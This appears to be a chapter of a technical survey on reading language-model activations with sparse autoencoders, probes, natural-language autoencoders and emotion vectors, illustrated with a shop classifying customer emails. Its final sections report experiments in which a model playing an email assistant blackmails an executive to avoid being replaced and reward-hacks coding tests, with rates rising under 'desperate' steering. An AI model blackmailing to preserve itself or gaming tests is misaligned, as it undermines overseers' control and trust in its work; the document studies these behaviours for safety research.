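### Features without labels

A probe measures a concept that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead provides a long list of candidate features, which it learns without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write its two halves as

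**z** = *f*(**x***W*ₑ + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = **z***W*_d + **b**_d

The encoder multiplies an activation vector **x** by the matrix *W*ₑ and adds an offset. The function *f* then sets all but the larger results to zero. Each entry of **z** is called a latent, and there are many more latents than entries in **x**. The decoder uses the few active latents to compute **x̂**, an approximation of the original vector. Training minimises

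‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and λ sets how strongly training penalises them. Tillman and Mossing's SAE for GPT-4o had about 512,000 latents, of which 64 were active at each token during training. They trained it on 136 billion tokens before adapting it to chat. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels".

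Another language model usually labels each latent by reading passages where the latent is active and writing a short description. These descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, though its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Jørgensen and Hansen instead match latents to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then test a label such as "baseball" by increasing the latent's activity and checking whether the model mentions baseball.

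If the shop finds a latent labelled "angry complaints", it can use its activity as a score without training anything, though it still needs labelled messages to choose a threshold and check the label. Alternatively, it can train a probe on several latents. Kantamneni and colleagues select the *k* latents with the largest values of

| mean of *z*ᵢ over positive examples − mean of *z*ᵢ over negative examples |

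and fit a logistic regression to them. They used 16 latents for probes that are easy to interpret and 128 for better performance.

### Whether latents make better probes

If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a probe built from them might need fewer examples or be less easily misled by accidental patterns in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary types of classifier on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. This procedure reflects practice, where an engineer has to choose a method before seeing the test results.

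With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to the selection lowered average AUC slightly, and an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding them also didn't help with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up 5% of the data. When the researchers corrupted up to half of the training labels, SAE probes showed no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison. On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

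Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion about SAE probes, which generally beat probes on raw activations on harassment, violence and factual errors. They recommend SAE probes when extra forward passes are not an option. However, the SAE probes transferred worse than ordinary last-token probes in two of four tests on a different kind of text. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

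Differences in pooling may explain much of the disagreement. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while their best ordinary probes used only the last token's activations. Taking the highest value of each raw activation entry doesn't work well, because the entries have no separate meanings and the combined vector may not resemble the activations at any token. An attention probe would be a fairer comparison, but Tillman and Mossing didn't include one.

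Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes reading only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6%. Adding an attention probe to the ordinary methods reduced this to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from the weaker baseline.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested SAE probes, but their main averages combine the best designs of every probe type. The averages are therefore evidence for using more negative examples, but not for using latents. However, their SAE probes kept improving with ten and twenty times as many synthetic positive examples, while some simpler probes got worse.

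On current evidence, an ordinary trained direction with suitable pooling is the better default if accuracy is all that matters. It also doesn't require training an SAE.

### What named features are good for

A named feature may still be useful because people can inspect its errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French. When they translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, so it was responding to the English wording rather than the idea of a living room. A shop with French customers could run the same check on an anger latent before relying on it.

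Inspection can also reveal problems in the training data. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent often correctly classified ungrammatical sentences that were mislabelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels.

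Ordinary probes can reveal the same problems with some extra work. A logistic regression trained on the ChatGPT dataset was also most active on punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Latents make this easier because public tools already display the passages that activate them, and because an engineer can remove one latent from a probe and keep the rest. The benefit may be small, though. Removing latents that OpenAI's o1 model judged less relevant raised AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the change in text had lowered it.

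It may also be possible to get named features without training an SAE. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, argues that the model's own neurons, the intermediate numbers inside each feed-forward step, are readable. Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons individually because one neuron can respond to several apparently unrelated subjects. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Goodfire team set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each forward pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons they studied had one main function, and AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. In a test against random text, another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

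However, random text is an easier comparison than the one a shop would face, since an anger detector has to distinguish furious complaints from polite ones. The tests also start with a neuron and look for a description that fits it, whereas a shop starts with a category and needs a neuron that matches. Given these results, the shop could search neurons for a readable feature with little effort, but it would still have to compare any candidate with an ordinary probe.

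### Descriptions in words

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in text instead of using a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation vector and generates a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

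Text descriptions of activations can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to find faulty training data that paired foreign prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. Someone would have had to suspect this problem before building a probe for it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with access to these descriptions discovered a test model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them.

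But the descriptions are generated text, so they incur the cost of output tokens, which readouts avoid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that each description is about 500 tokens long, and they consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens each, describing every position in the shop's 1,000-token prompt would take 500,000 output tokens, compared with 300 for the written answer in the earlier cost example.

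*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studies how to describe fewer positions. The publicly released autoencoders it uses write about 130 tokens per activation. The researchers generated 4.7 million descriptions and trained a simple model to choose positions based on the structure of the chat, such as who is speaking and where a turn ends. They counted a success when at least one description identified the threat. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate of describing all of them. For the shop's prompt, 5% would be 50 descriptions totaling 6,500 tokens, which is still more than 20 times the length of the written answer.

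The descriptions can also be false, and sometimes quote phrases that don't appear in the text. A linear probe can be wrong about anger, for example, but it can't invent quotations because it doesn't generate text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors in the descriptions stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur at neighbouring tokens.

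There is good evidence that the descriptions draw on the activations and not just the wording of the prompt. Torrielli and colleagues trained versions of a model to conceal different words, then gave them identical prompts. The descriptions named the model's own concealed word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. For the shop, a natural language autoencoder would be most useful for investigating a few conversations where the probe's score and the staff's judgement disagree.

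## Reading what a text is about

The easiest properties to read from activations are those that depend only on the text, such as its topic, its sentiment and any threats in it. For example, an email to a shop about a late refund is a complaint whichever model reads it and whatever the shop's assistant replies. The shop can therefore use any model to read the email, even one that had no part in the conversation.

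Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 6,144 latents on a version of BERT that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. One latent, an example of a topic feature, responds to sports statistics, and at every level of its activity the classifier gave "sports" a high average probability. Their tool also ranks latents by the classification errors associated with them, so an engineer can look for the phrases that lead the classifier to mistake science articles for business news.

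### Probes that use every layer

The usual design reads one layer that an engineer has picked by trial and error. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let training decide where to look. Their probe combines the token vectors within each layer into one summary, combines the layer summaries into a single vector, and applies a linear classifier to the result. They tried three ways of combining vectors. The simplest takes the mean or maximum of each entry. The second is a weighted average with a trained direction **w**:

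*s*ᵢ = tanh(**w**·**x**ᵢ),  *a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ),  **v** = Σ *a*ᵢ**x**ᵢ

Because tanh keeps every *s*ᵢ between −1 and 1, one token can get at most *e*² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. An angry sentence of 20 tokens in a 2,000-token conversation could therefore get at most 7% of the total weight, so this design probably suits short messages better than long ones. The third option is a small attention network with about 35 million adjustable numbers, which mixes information between the vectors before pooling them.

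The table shows results for probes on Llama-3.2-3B. ToxicChat and WildGuardMix are collections of prompts labeled for toxic or harmful content. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Method | ToxicChat (F1) | WildGuardMix (F1) | Film reviews (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum | 73.5 | 82.8 | 94.1% |
| Weighted average | 80.5 | 86.0 | 95.1% |
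| Attention network | 84.5 | 88.6 | 95.2% |
| Classifier on the scores for the first output token (MULI) | 77.8 | 83.8 | 86.5% |
| A separate, specialised model | 82.2 | 88.9 | 95.3% |

The specialised model for ToxicChat has 780 million parameters, the one for WildGuardMix has 7 billion, and the one for the film reviews has 418 million. The attention probe roughly matched all three. Meyoyan and Del Corro repeated the ToxicChat test on two other models, and the three designs ranked in the same order.

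Llama-3.2-3B classified the sentiment of film reviews with only 78% accuracy when prompted directly, and 92% when it reasoned first. The low accuracy is due more to the model's small size than to prompting, since the best large model in Valdes Gonzalez's tests did much better with a prompt alone.

These probes add more time than one would expect from the operation counts for a linear probe. Processing a ToxicChat prompt and producing one token took 26.4 milliseconds without a probe, 29.7 with simple pooling and 40.3 with the attention network. The attention network adds about half the time of the original pass, but only once per message. Running a separate guard model first added between 62 and 97 milliseconds.

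Performance fell when the type of text changed. The attention probe scored 72.9 on ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix, compared with 84.5 after training on ToxicChat, and simple pooling fell to 53.3. The attention probe was still competitive with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model that scored 70.8 on ToxicChat. But Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that a probe may fail on new kinds of harm without any sign that it has failed, and that a guard model may generalise more broadly because it can reason about a text.

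### One classifier for many questions

Each of these probes answers a single question. If the shop later wants to find customers who mention a competitor, it has to label more messages and train another probe. *Don't let the LLM speak, just probe it* (James Padolsey, 2026) describes a probe that takes the question as part of its input.

The prompt contains a text, a criterion in plain English and a short cue such as "Assessment:". In one example, the text is by someone who used to hate a product and now loves it, and the criterion is that the writer currently likes the product. The software runs the prefill and takes the activation vector at the last prompt token, about 70% of the way up the layers. A small neural network turns this vector into a score. Isotonic regression then fits a non-decreasing curve to labelled examples to adjust the scores, so that about 70% of the cases that score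 0.7 satisfy their criterion.

To train the small network, Padolsey has a leading language model write a few thousand examples, each with a text *t*, a criterion *c* and a label *y* that is 1 if the text satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If **h**(*t*, *c*) is the activation vector, training looks for a function *g* such that

*g*(**h**(*t*, *c*)) ≈ *y*(*t*, *c*)

With a single criterion, such as "the writer likes the product", *g* could succeed by detecting friendly words. Varying the criterion removes this shortcut. The same review can appear once with "the writer currently likes the product", labelled 1, and again with "the writer currently dislikes the product", labelled 0. The friendly words appear both times, so they can't explain the different labels. The wording of the criterion can't explain them either, as long as similar criteria appear with both labels. The label depends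 on whether the text matches the criterion.

The language model does the matching itself, because attention carries information from the text to the criterion and the cue that follow it. The small network only has to learn how the activations represent a match. It can also score a criterion that never appeared in training if the model represents matches for that criterion in much the same way.

The method builds on earlier work. Tillman and Mossing also put a question after the text, but they trained a new probe for each question. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, replaced class labels with fuller descriptions and trained probes without labelled data. Some small classifiers, such as GLiClass, also accept new categories at run time, but Padolsey argues that they lack modern language models' understanding and capacity for long texts.

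An optional step adapts the language model with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of extra weights. A stronger model receives the correct label for each example and writes one sentence justifying it. LoRA then trains the smaller model to produce that sentence from the same prompt. The training is meant to make the verdict easier to read at the cue, so at run time the software stops the model before it writes the sentence. Padolsey reports that the unmodified model already achieves most of the performance.

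The published version, nopenet's *Predicate*, uses IBM's Granite 4.0 micro model and reads layer 28. It scored the criterion "the customer is at risk of churning" at 0.97 for a customer who was comparing the company with two competitors and about ready to switch. Its average AUC was 0.890 on 6,116 items from the developer's own tests. The model card includes no result for Granite's own yes-or-no answers on these items, so it's unclear how much the trained network adds.

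nopenet recommends the classifier for topic, sentiment, intent and questions about whom a statement describes. It advises against using it to check facts, compare numbers or decide whether evidence supports a claim. The shop could therefore use it to find customers who want a refund, but should use ordinary code to find those who have waited more than 14 days. The classifier did worst on implicature, where a writer suggests something without stating it.

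The software processes each email once and reuses the result for every criterion, but each criterion still takes about as much computation as a yes-or-no question of the same length. The LoRA weights also change the activations, so the adapted model has to process the email separately from the assistant. Padolsey's method is best seen as a flexible classifier, an alternative to small models and short prompts.

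### How probing differs from asking

A one-token answer also comes from the activations at the last prompt token. If **h** is the vector there after the final layer, and **u** is a word's column in the output matrix, then

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = σ((**u**_yes − **u**_no)·**h**)

This has the same form as a linear probe, except that its direction comes from the model's general training rather than from labelled examples for the specific question. Padolsey's method reads an earlier layer, uses a network trained to recognise matches, and calibrates the result.

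Training a direction may add little when the model can already answer the question well. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, asked Qwen3-8B to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether cancer patients would die within 90 days. The one-token answer had a mean AUC of 0.858 across 11 types of cancer. A linear probe on the final-layer activations from the same prompt, trained on 8,126 records, reached 0.868. Rewording the question made a bigger difference, as another version of the prompt reached only 0.828. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 0.871 without any training examples.

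Death within 90 days would occur after the notes were written, so a summary of them can't settle whether it will happen. All the methods may be close to the limit of what can be predicted from the notes, which would hide larger differences between the methods.

The same study shows why a one-token answer needs a threshold based on labelled cases. With the original wording and a threshold of 0.5, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, though only 16% died, and its accuracy was 47%. The better wording raised accuracy to 75%, and choosing a threshold for each cancer raised it to 86.5%, only 3 percentage points better than predicting survival for everyone.

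Probing has a larger advantage when the categories are unfamiliar. *Structured but Silent* (2026) sorts user queries by the capabilities needed to answer them, using a scheme with three dimensions (source, transformation and world effect). Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the full classification right for 94% of queries, compared with 68% when the model itself was prompted with four examples. Four examples are probably too few to show where a specialised scheme draws its boundaries, but a probe can learn them from a full training set. A probe would probably help the shop less with "angry" than with a complaint category that only its own staff use.

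### Changes in wording, language and source

A classifier can do well on familiar text by relying on keywords. To test this, *Structured but Silent* includes 220 queries with misleading wording. On these, the probes lost more than a third of their accuracy, falling to 60%. A classifier that used only word counts fell from 83% to 39%, and one that used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, fell from 84% to 37%. The activations evidently contain more information than keywords alone.

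Classifiers also make more errors in languages they weren't trained on. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, built classifiers from the SAE latents of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They added up each latent's activity over the whole text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and fitted a logistic regression. When they trained a toxicity classifier on English and tested it on other languages, F1 was 15% to 20% lower than when they trained it on the language being tested. Translating the messages into English first did no better than training on the original language. This is a reason for a shop with French customers to label some French messages.

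The SAE classifiers generally beat both a last-token probe and a word-frequency classifier at detecting jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxicity in several languages. However, the SAE classifiers used every token, while the probe used only the last. The same imbalance accounted for much of the SAE advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. Gallifant and colleagues also did not compare the SAE classifiers with fine-tuned classifiers. They report transfer between models, but the task in that test was to predict whether a larger model would answer a question correctly, which depends on the model as well as the text.

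Machine authorship is harder to detect because a text provides only clues to its origin. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to detect machine-written text, using 610,000 documents by people and 41 language models. They also built a detector from the unmodified Gemma-2-2B by fitting a logistic regression to the highest activity of each SAE latent at four layers. The table gives AUC, followed by the share of machine-written texts caught when 5% of human texts are wrongly flagged.

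| Detector | Text like the training data | COLING test set (unfamiliar text) | RAID test set (unfamiliar text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998, 99% | 0.856, 53% | 0.936, 75% |
| SAE latents of the original Gemma | 0.971, 84% | 0.942, 82% | 0.952, 86% |
| Grammar and style features | 0.819, 36% | 0.777, 34% | 0.775, 44% |

The fine-tuned detector did better than the SAE detector on familiar text but worse on unfamiliar text, probably because fine-tuning fitted it too closely to the training data. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the original model, so the SAE detector's advantage on unfamiliar text might come from the SAE or simply from leaving the model unchanged. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes often do worse than logistic regression on changed text, which makes it more likely that the advantage comes from leaving the model unchanged. A 5%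 false positive rate would still mean wrongly accusing 50 of every 1,000 human authors.

Named latents helped the researchers find weaknesses in their data. Every classifier they trained recognised machine-written peer reviews almost perfectly. One latent, which responds to punctuation after bold headings, was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Reviews that a chatbot wrote in plain paragraphs would lack this punctuation. In the detector for general text, some of the strongest latents of the original Gemma responded to web-page code and software licences, which may indicate where a document came from more than who wrote it.

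To make the detector easier to audit, Dugan and colleagues removed the latents whose automatic descriptions predicted their activity poorly. This lowered AUC on RAID from 0.952 to 0.930. They also checked some descriptions informally and found that about half matched their latents almost perfectly, while the others were too broad to varying degrees.

A few labelled examples of the new text can recover much of the lost performance. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 examples from the target data raised the mean AUC of their probes for high-stakes conversations from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, it rose above 0.97, higher than the AUC of a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama.

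### Searching a whole archive

Classification starts with a category, but the shop may only want to know what changed in its complaints this year. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use SAE latents for such open questions. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest activity of each of 65,536 latents at layer 50. Each document then has a list of numbers, one per latent, and most of the latents have a short description. The same reader model works for texts by people or by any other model.

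To compare two collections, the researchers calculate the share of documents in each collection that activate each latent, then subtract one share from the other. A language model writes new descriptions for the latents with the largest differences and summarises those descriptions. In one test, the researchers used this method to find that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. A separate language model checked the responses and confirmed the difference.

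The researchers also look for concepts that appear together unusually often. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*)*p*(*j*))] / (−log *p*(*i*, *j*))

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of documents in which latent *i* is active, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share in which both latents are active. If two latents are active in the same 10 of 1,000 documents and nowhere else, the score is log 100 / log 100 = 1, the maximum, even though they appear together in only 1% of documents. If two latents are independent, the score is 0. The researchers keep only pairs with dissimilar descriptions, to exclude obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet".

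They tested this by hiding ten generated texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, while a language model that read the collection found them inconsistently when the order of the texts changed. The method also found a real problem in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. Answers to maths prompts often included "I hope it is correct", and Tülu 3 had learned to write this phrase, sometimes even in answers to coding questions.

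SAE embeddings can also find texts that have a property without mentioning it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned one that kept repeating itself. A search for sarcasm in the shop's emails could in principle find sarcastic emails, not just those that mention sarcasm.

Jiang and colleagues report that comparing datasets with a language model takes two to eight times as many tokens as with SAE embeddings. Comparing individual models with nine others took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25 to 28 million with a language model, which had to reread the answers for every comparison. Comparing just two models took 0.7 million tokens with the SAE and 1.3 to 1.7 million with a language model. The difference in price could be smaller, because about two-thirds of the SAE tokens in the larger test went through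 Llama 3.3 70B, while the language-model methods mainly used the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The token counts exclude training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done.

The method does less well when the differences are simple. In a test on film descriptions with known genres, its top five latents scored 0.75 for similarity to the correct genre, while GPT-5 scored 0.90 when asked for the main difference. Ordinary embeddings also take less compute. The shop would gain most from an SAE if it wanted to make many comparisons within the same archive and didn't know what to look for.

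### When a small classifier is the better choice

For a fixed category with thousands of labelled examples, a small fine-tuned model is hard to beat. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's tests, DeBERTa and RoBERTa were about as accurate as the best probe on film reviews, and both take far less compute to run on stored text. nopenet calls small classifiers "efficient peers" of its own system for ordinary questions where the categories are given at run time.

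A probe makes more sense when a large model is already processing the text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreak attempts about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. For a 70-billion-parameter assistant, a probe would replace a 1.4-billion-parameter classifier and add almost no computation. Using a large model's activations may also be worth the extra computation when the wording is misleading or the text is too long for a small classifier.

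Engels, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on the Gemini probes, thinks people should usually classify things with a language model rather than a probe, though efficiency can justify an exception. If the shop has a question about last year's emails that it will ask only once, it can give a cheap model a short prompt instead of training a classifier, though staff should still check a sample of the answers.

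## Reading emotion

The classifiers described above detect properties of existing text. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic have used similar readouts to study which emotion concepts are active while a model writes its own replies, and whether these affect what it does. They call the directions they found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 "emotion vectors". They say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person under the influence of an emotion would, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help to cause this. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

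### From stories to vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words and 100 everyday premises, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. For every combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories, or 1,200 per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The researchers banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms from each story, because otherwise the "angry" vector might have captured little more than the word "angry". A story about anger had to convey it through actions, dialogue and body language.

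They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If **μ**ₑ is the average over all the stories for emotion *e*, the first version of its vector is

**v**ₑ = **μ**ₑ − (1/171) Σ **μ**ₖ

Subtracting the average across emotions removes whatever the stories have in common, including the fact that they are stories.

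These vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main directions in which the activations varied. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variance, collected them in a matrix **U**, and removed them from each vector:

**ṽ**ₑ = (**I** − **UU**ᵀ)**v**ₑ

A reading is the score of one token's activations along **ṽ**ₑ. Most results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

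Removing the neutral directions made the readings in Claude less noisy but didn't change the overall findings. This step seems to matter more in small models. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built vectors for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Removing the neutral directions raised the AUC for recognising an emotion, averaged over all layers, from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one. At the layers they chose for later tests, a single direction accounted for over 99% of the variance in neutral text, and it had probably obscured the differences between emotions.

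### Checks on the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. One writer has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. Another's dog of fourteen years died that morning. At the colon just before the assistant's reply, the vector for the implied emotion was generally active. But the "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, probably because the model was about to answer sympathetically. Readings at this position therefore mix the user's situation with the tone of the coming reply.

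The vectors could still have passed this test by responding to words like "eviction", so the researchers also wrote messages in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain (the cheerful Tylenol user described earlier is a variant of this test). As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. To produce this pattern, the model has to combine the number with what it has learned about the drug, which is good evidence that the vectors respond to meaning. However, a larger dose makes the situation both more dangerous and more frightening, so the test can't show whether the "afraid" vector tracks danger or fear.

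The choice of layer also affects the result. When a user wrote that they were not feeling a positive emotion, the vector for that emotion was active in the early layers but dropped to almost zero by the late layers. A monitor that read an early layer would count emotions that the user had denied.

The vectors are also arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. They differ most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are. The direction of second-greatest difference runs roughly from low to high arousal, or intensity, and correlates at 0.66 with people's ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this similarity as a sanity check, since a simple model of word meanings might show the same structure.

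### Preferences and tone

To test whether the vectors correlate with behaviour, the researchers compiled 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer from every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They took the more probable label, "A" or "B", as its answer and calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as chess federations do for players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

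In a separate prompt, the researchers asked how the model would feel about each activity and took readings at the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74, so each accounts for about half the variance in the ratings. The paper gives these as examples of strong correlations, so a typical emotion would predict the ratings less well. The activities also range from kindness to fraud, and almost any measure that separates good deeds from bad ones would correlate with the ratings.

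To test whether the vectors also influence the choice, the researchers steered the model at the words describing half of the activities and repeated the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an unchanged opponent would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between each vector's reading and the ratings, so the vectors that best predicted preferences also tended to change them most. But the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a large change. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can alter a choice, but gives weaker evidence of how much they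 do so at ordinary levels.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar comparison with 3,600 tasks and four models. Preference correlated more strongly with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three emotions most correlated with preference. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic took these readings just before the reply and used mostly realistic tasks, many of which involved people in trouble. Still, a pleasant reading is not a reliable sign that a model prefers a task.

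The evidence about tone also weakened under a harder test. The correlation of 0.87 described earlier compared readings at the colon with readings during the reply, and both came from the same vectors. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected replies to 450 questions about the model's own circumstances and had a language model judge the emotion each reply expressed. The correlations between readings and judgements ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for pleasantness, so even the best reading accounted for about a fifth of the variance. The replies may have been too similar in tone to allow higher correlations. Some also described an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model wrote of "something that functions like resistance" and denied that it was distress. The judge gave this reply a low score for expressed emotion, but the readings for depression were two standard deviations above their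 average. A shop that wants to know how its assistant sounds would do better to run a small classifier on the finished reply.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex. It learns from company emails that an executive who is having an affair is about to replace it or restrict its abilities. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings before the model had written anything. Those readings are the same for all 50 runs of a version, so the result compares only six prompts and suggests at most that the readings could help rank prompts by risk.

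The cheating test uses coding tasks that a model cannot complete honestly. One task is to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The numbers in the test lists happen to be evenly spaced, so the model can pass by using a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. This is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test but not its purpose.

The table shows how often the model misbehaved in one blackmail scenario and on the list task. The added vectors were 5% as long as a typical activation vector, which is a tenth of the strength used in the preference experiment.

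| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, moving from strong steering against "desperate" to strong steering towards it raised cheating from about 5% to 70%. This is good evidence that the vectors can influence misconduct, but much weaker evidence that their natural activity predicts it. Showing that would require counting how often the reading was high in many unsteered runs, both with and without cheating. For cheating, the researchers describe one transcript in detail. The "desperate" reading rose as tests failed, peaked around the decision to use the formula, and fell after the tests passed. The main results don't include an AUC or a false positive rate.

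Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so an emotion's unpleasantness doesn't by itself explain its effect. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model showed fewer moral reservations. Moderate steering towards anger also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage and so didn't count as blackmail. The researchers used an early version of the model for these tests because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test.

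The best argument for reading activations here is that the text may contain no warning signs. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", it cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated just as often on the list task, but its reasoning looked composed, so someone reading only the text would have missed the desperation in its activations. But the researchers had added that desperation by steering, so the experiment doesn't show how often high readings and composed text occur together without steering.

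### Whose emotion it is

In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" reading first jumps when the model processes an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair secret. It rises again when the model reasons about its own deadline. The same vector is active both times, and the reading doesn't identify whose desperation it is.

Sofroniew and colleagues call the vectors "local" because they represent whichever emotion matters for the current words or the next few. If Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. In another test, two people in a text feel different emotions. When the text mentions the first person again, that person's emotion becomes active in the later layers and the other person's stays low. The model can use attention to look up an emotion from earlier in the text, so it doesn't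 have to keep the emotion active at every token.

The researchers also generated conversations in which the user and the assistant had different emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were almost perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. The pattern held when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and they found no emotion vectors specific to the assistant. So the ordinary "angry" vector is a poor measure of the customer's anger while the shop's assistant is writing. The shop should read that vector at the customer's own words, or build a separate one for the other speaker's emotion.

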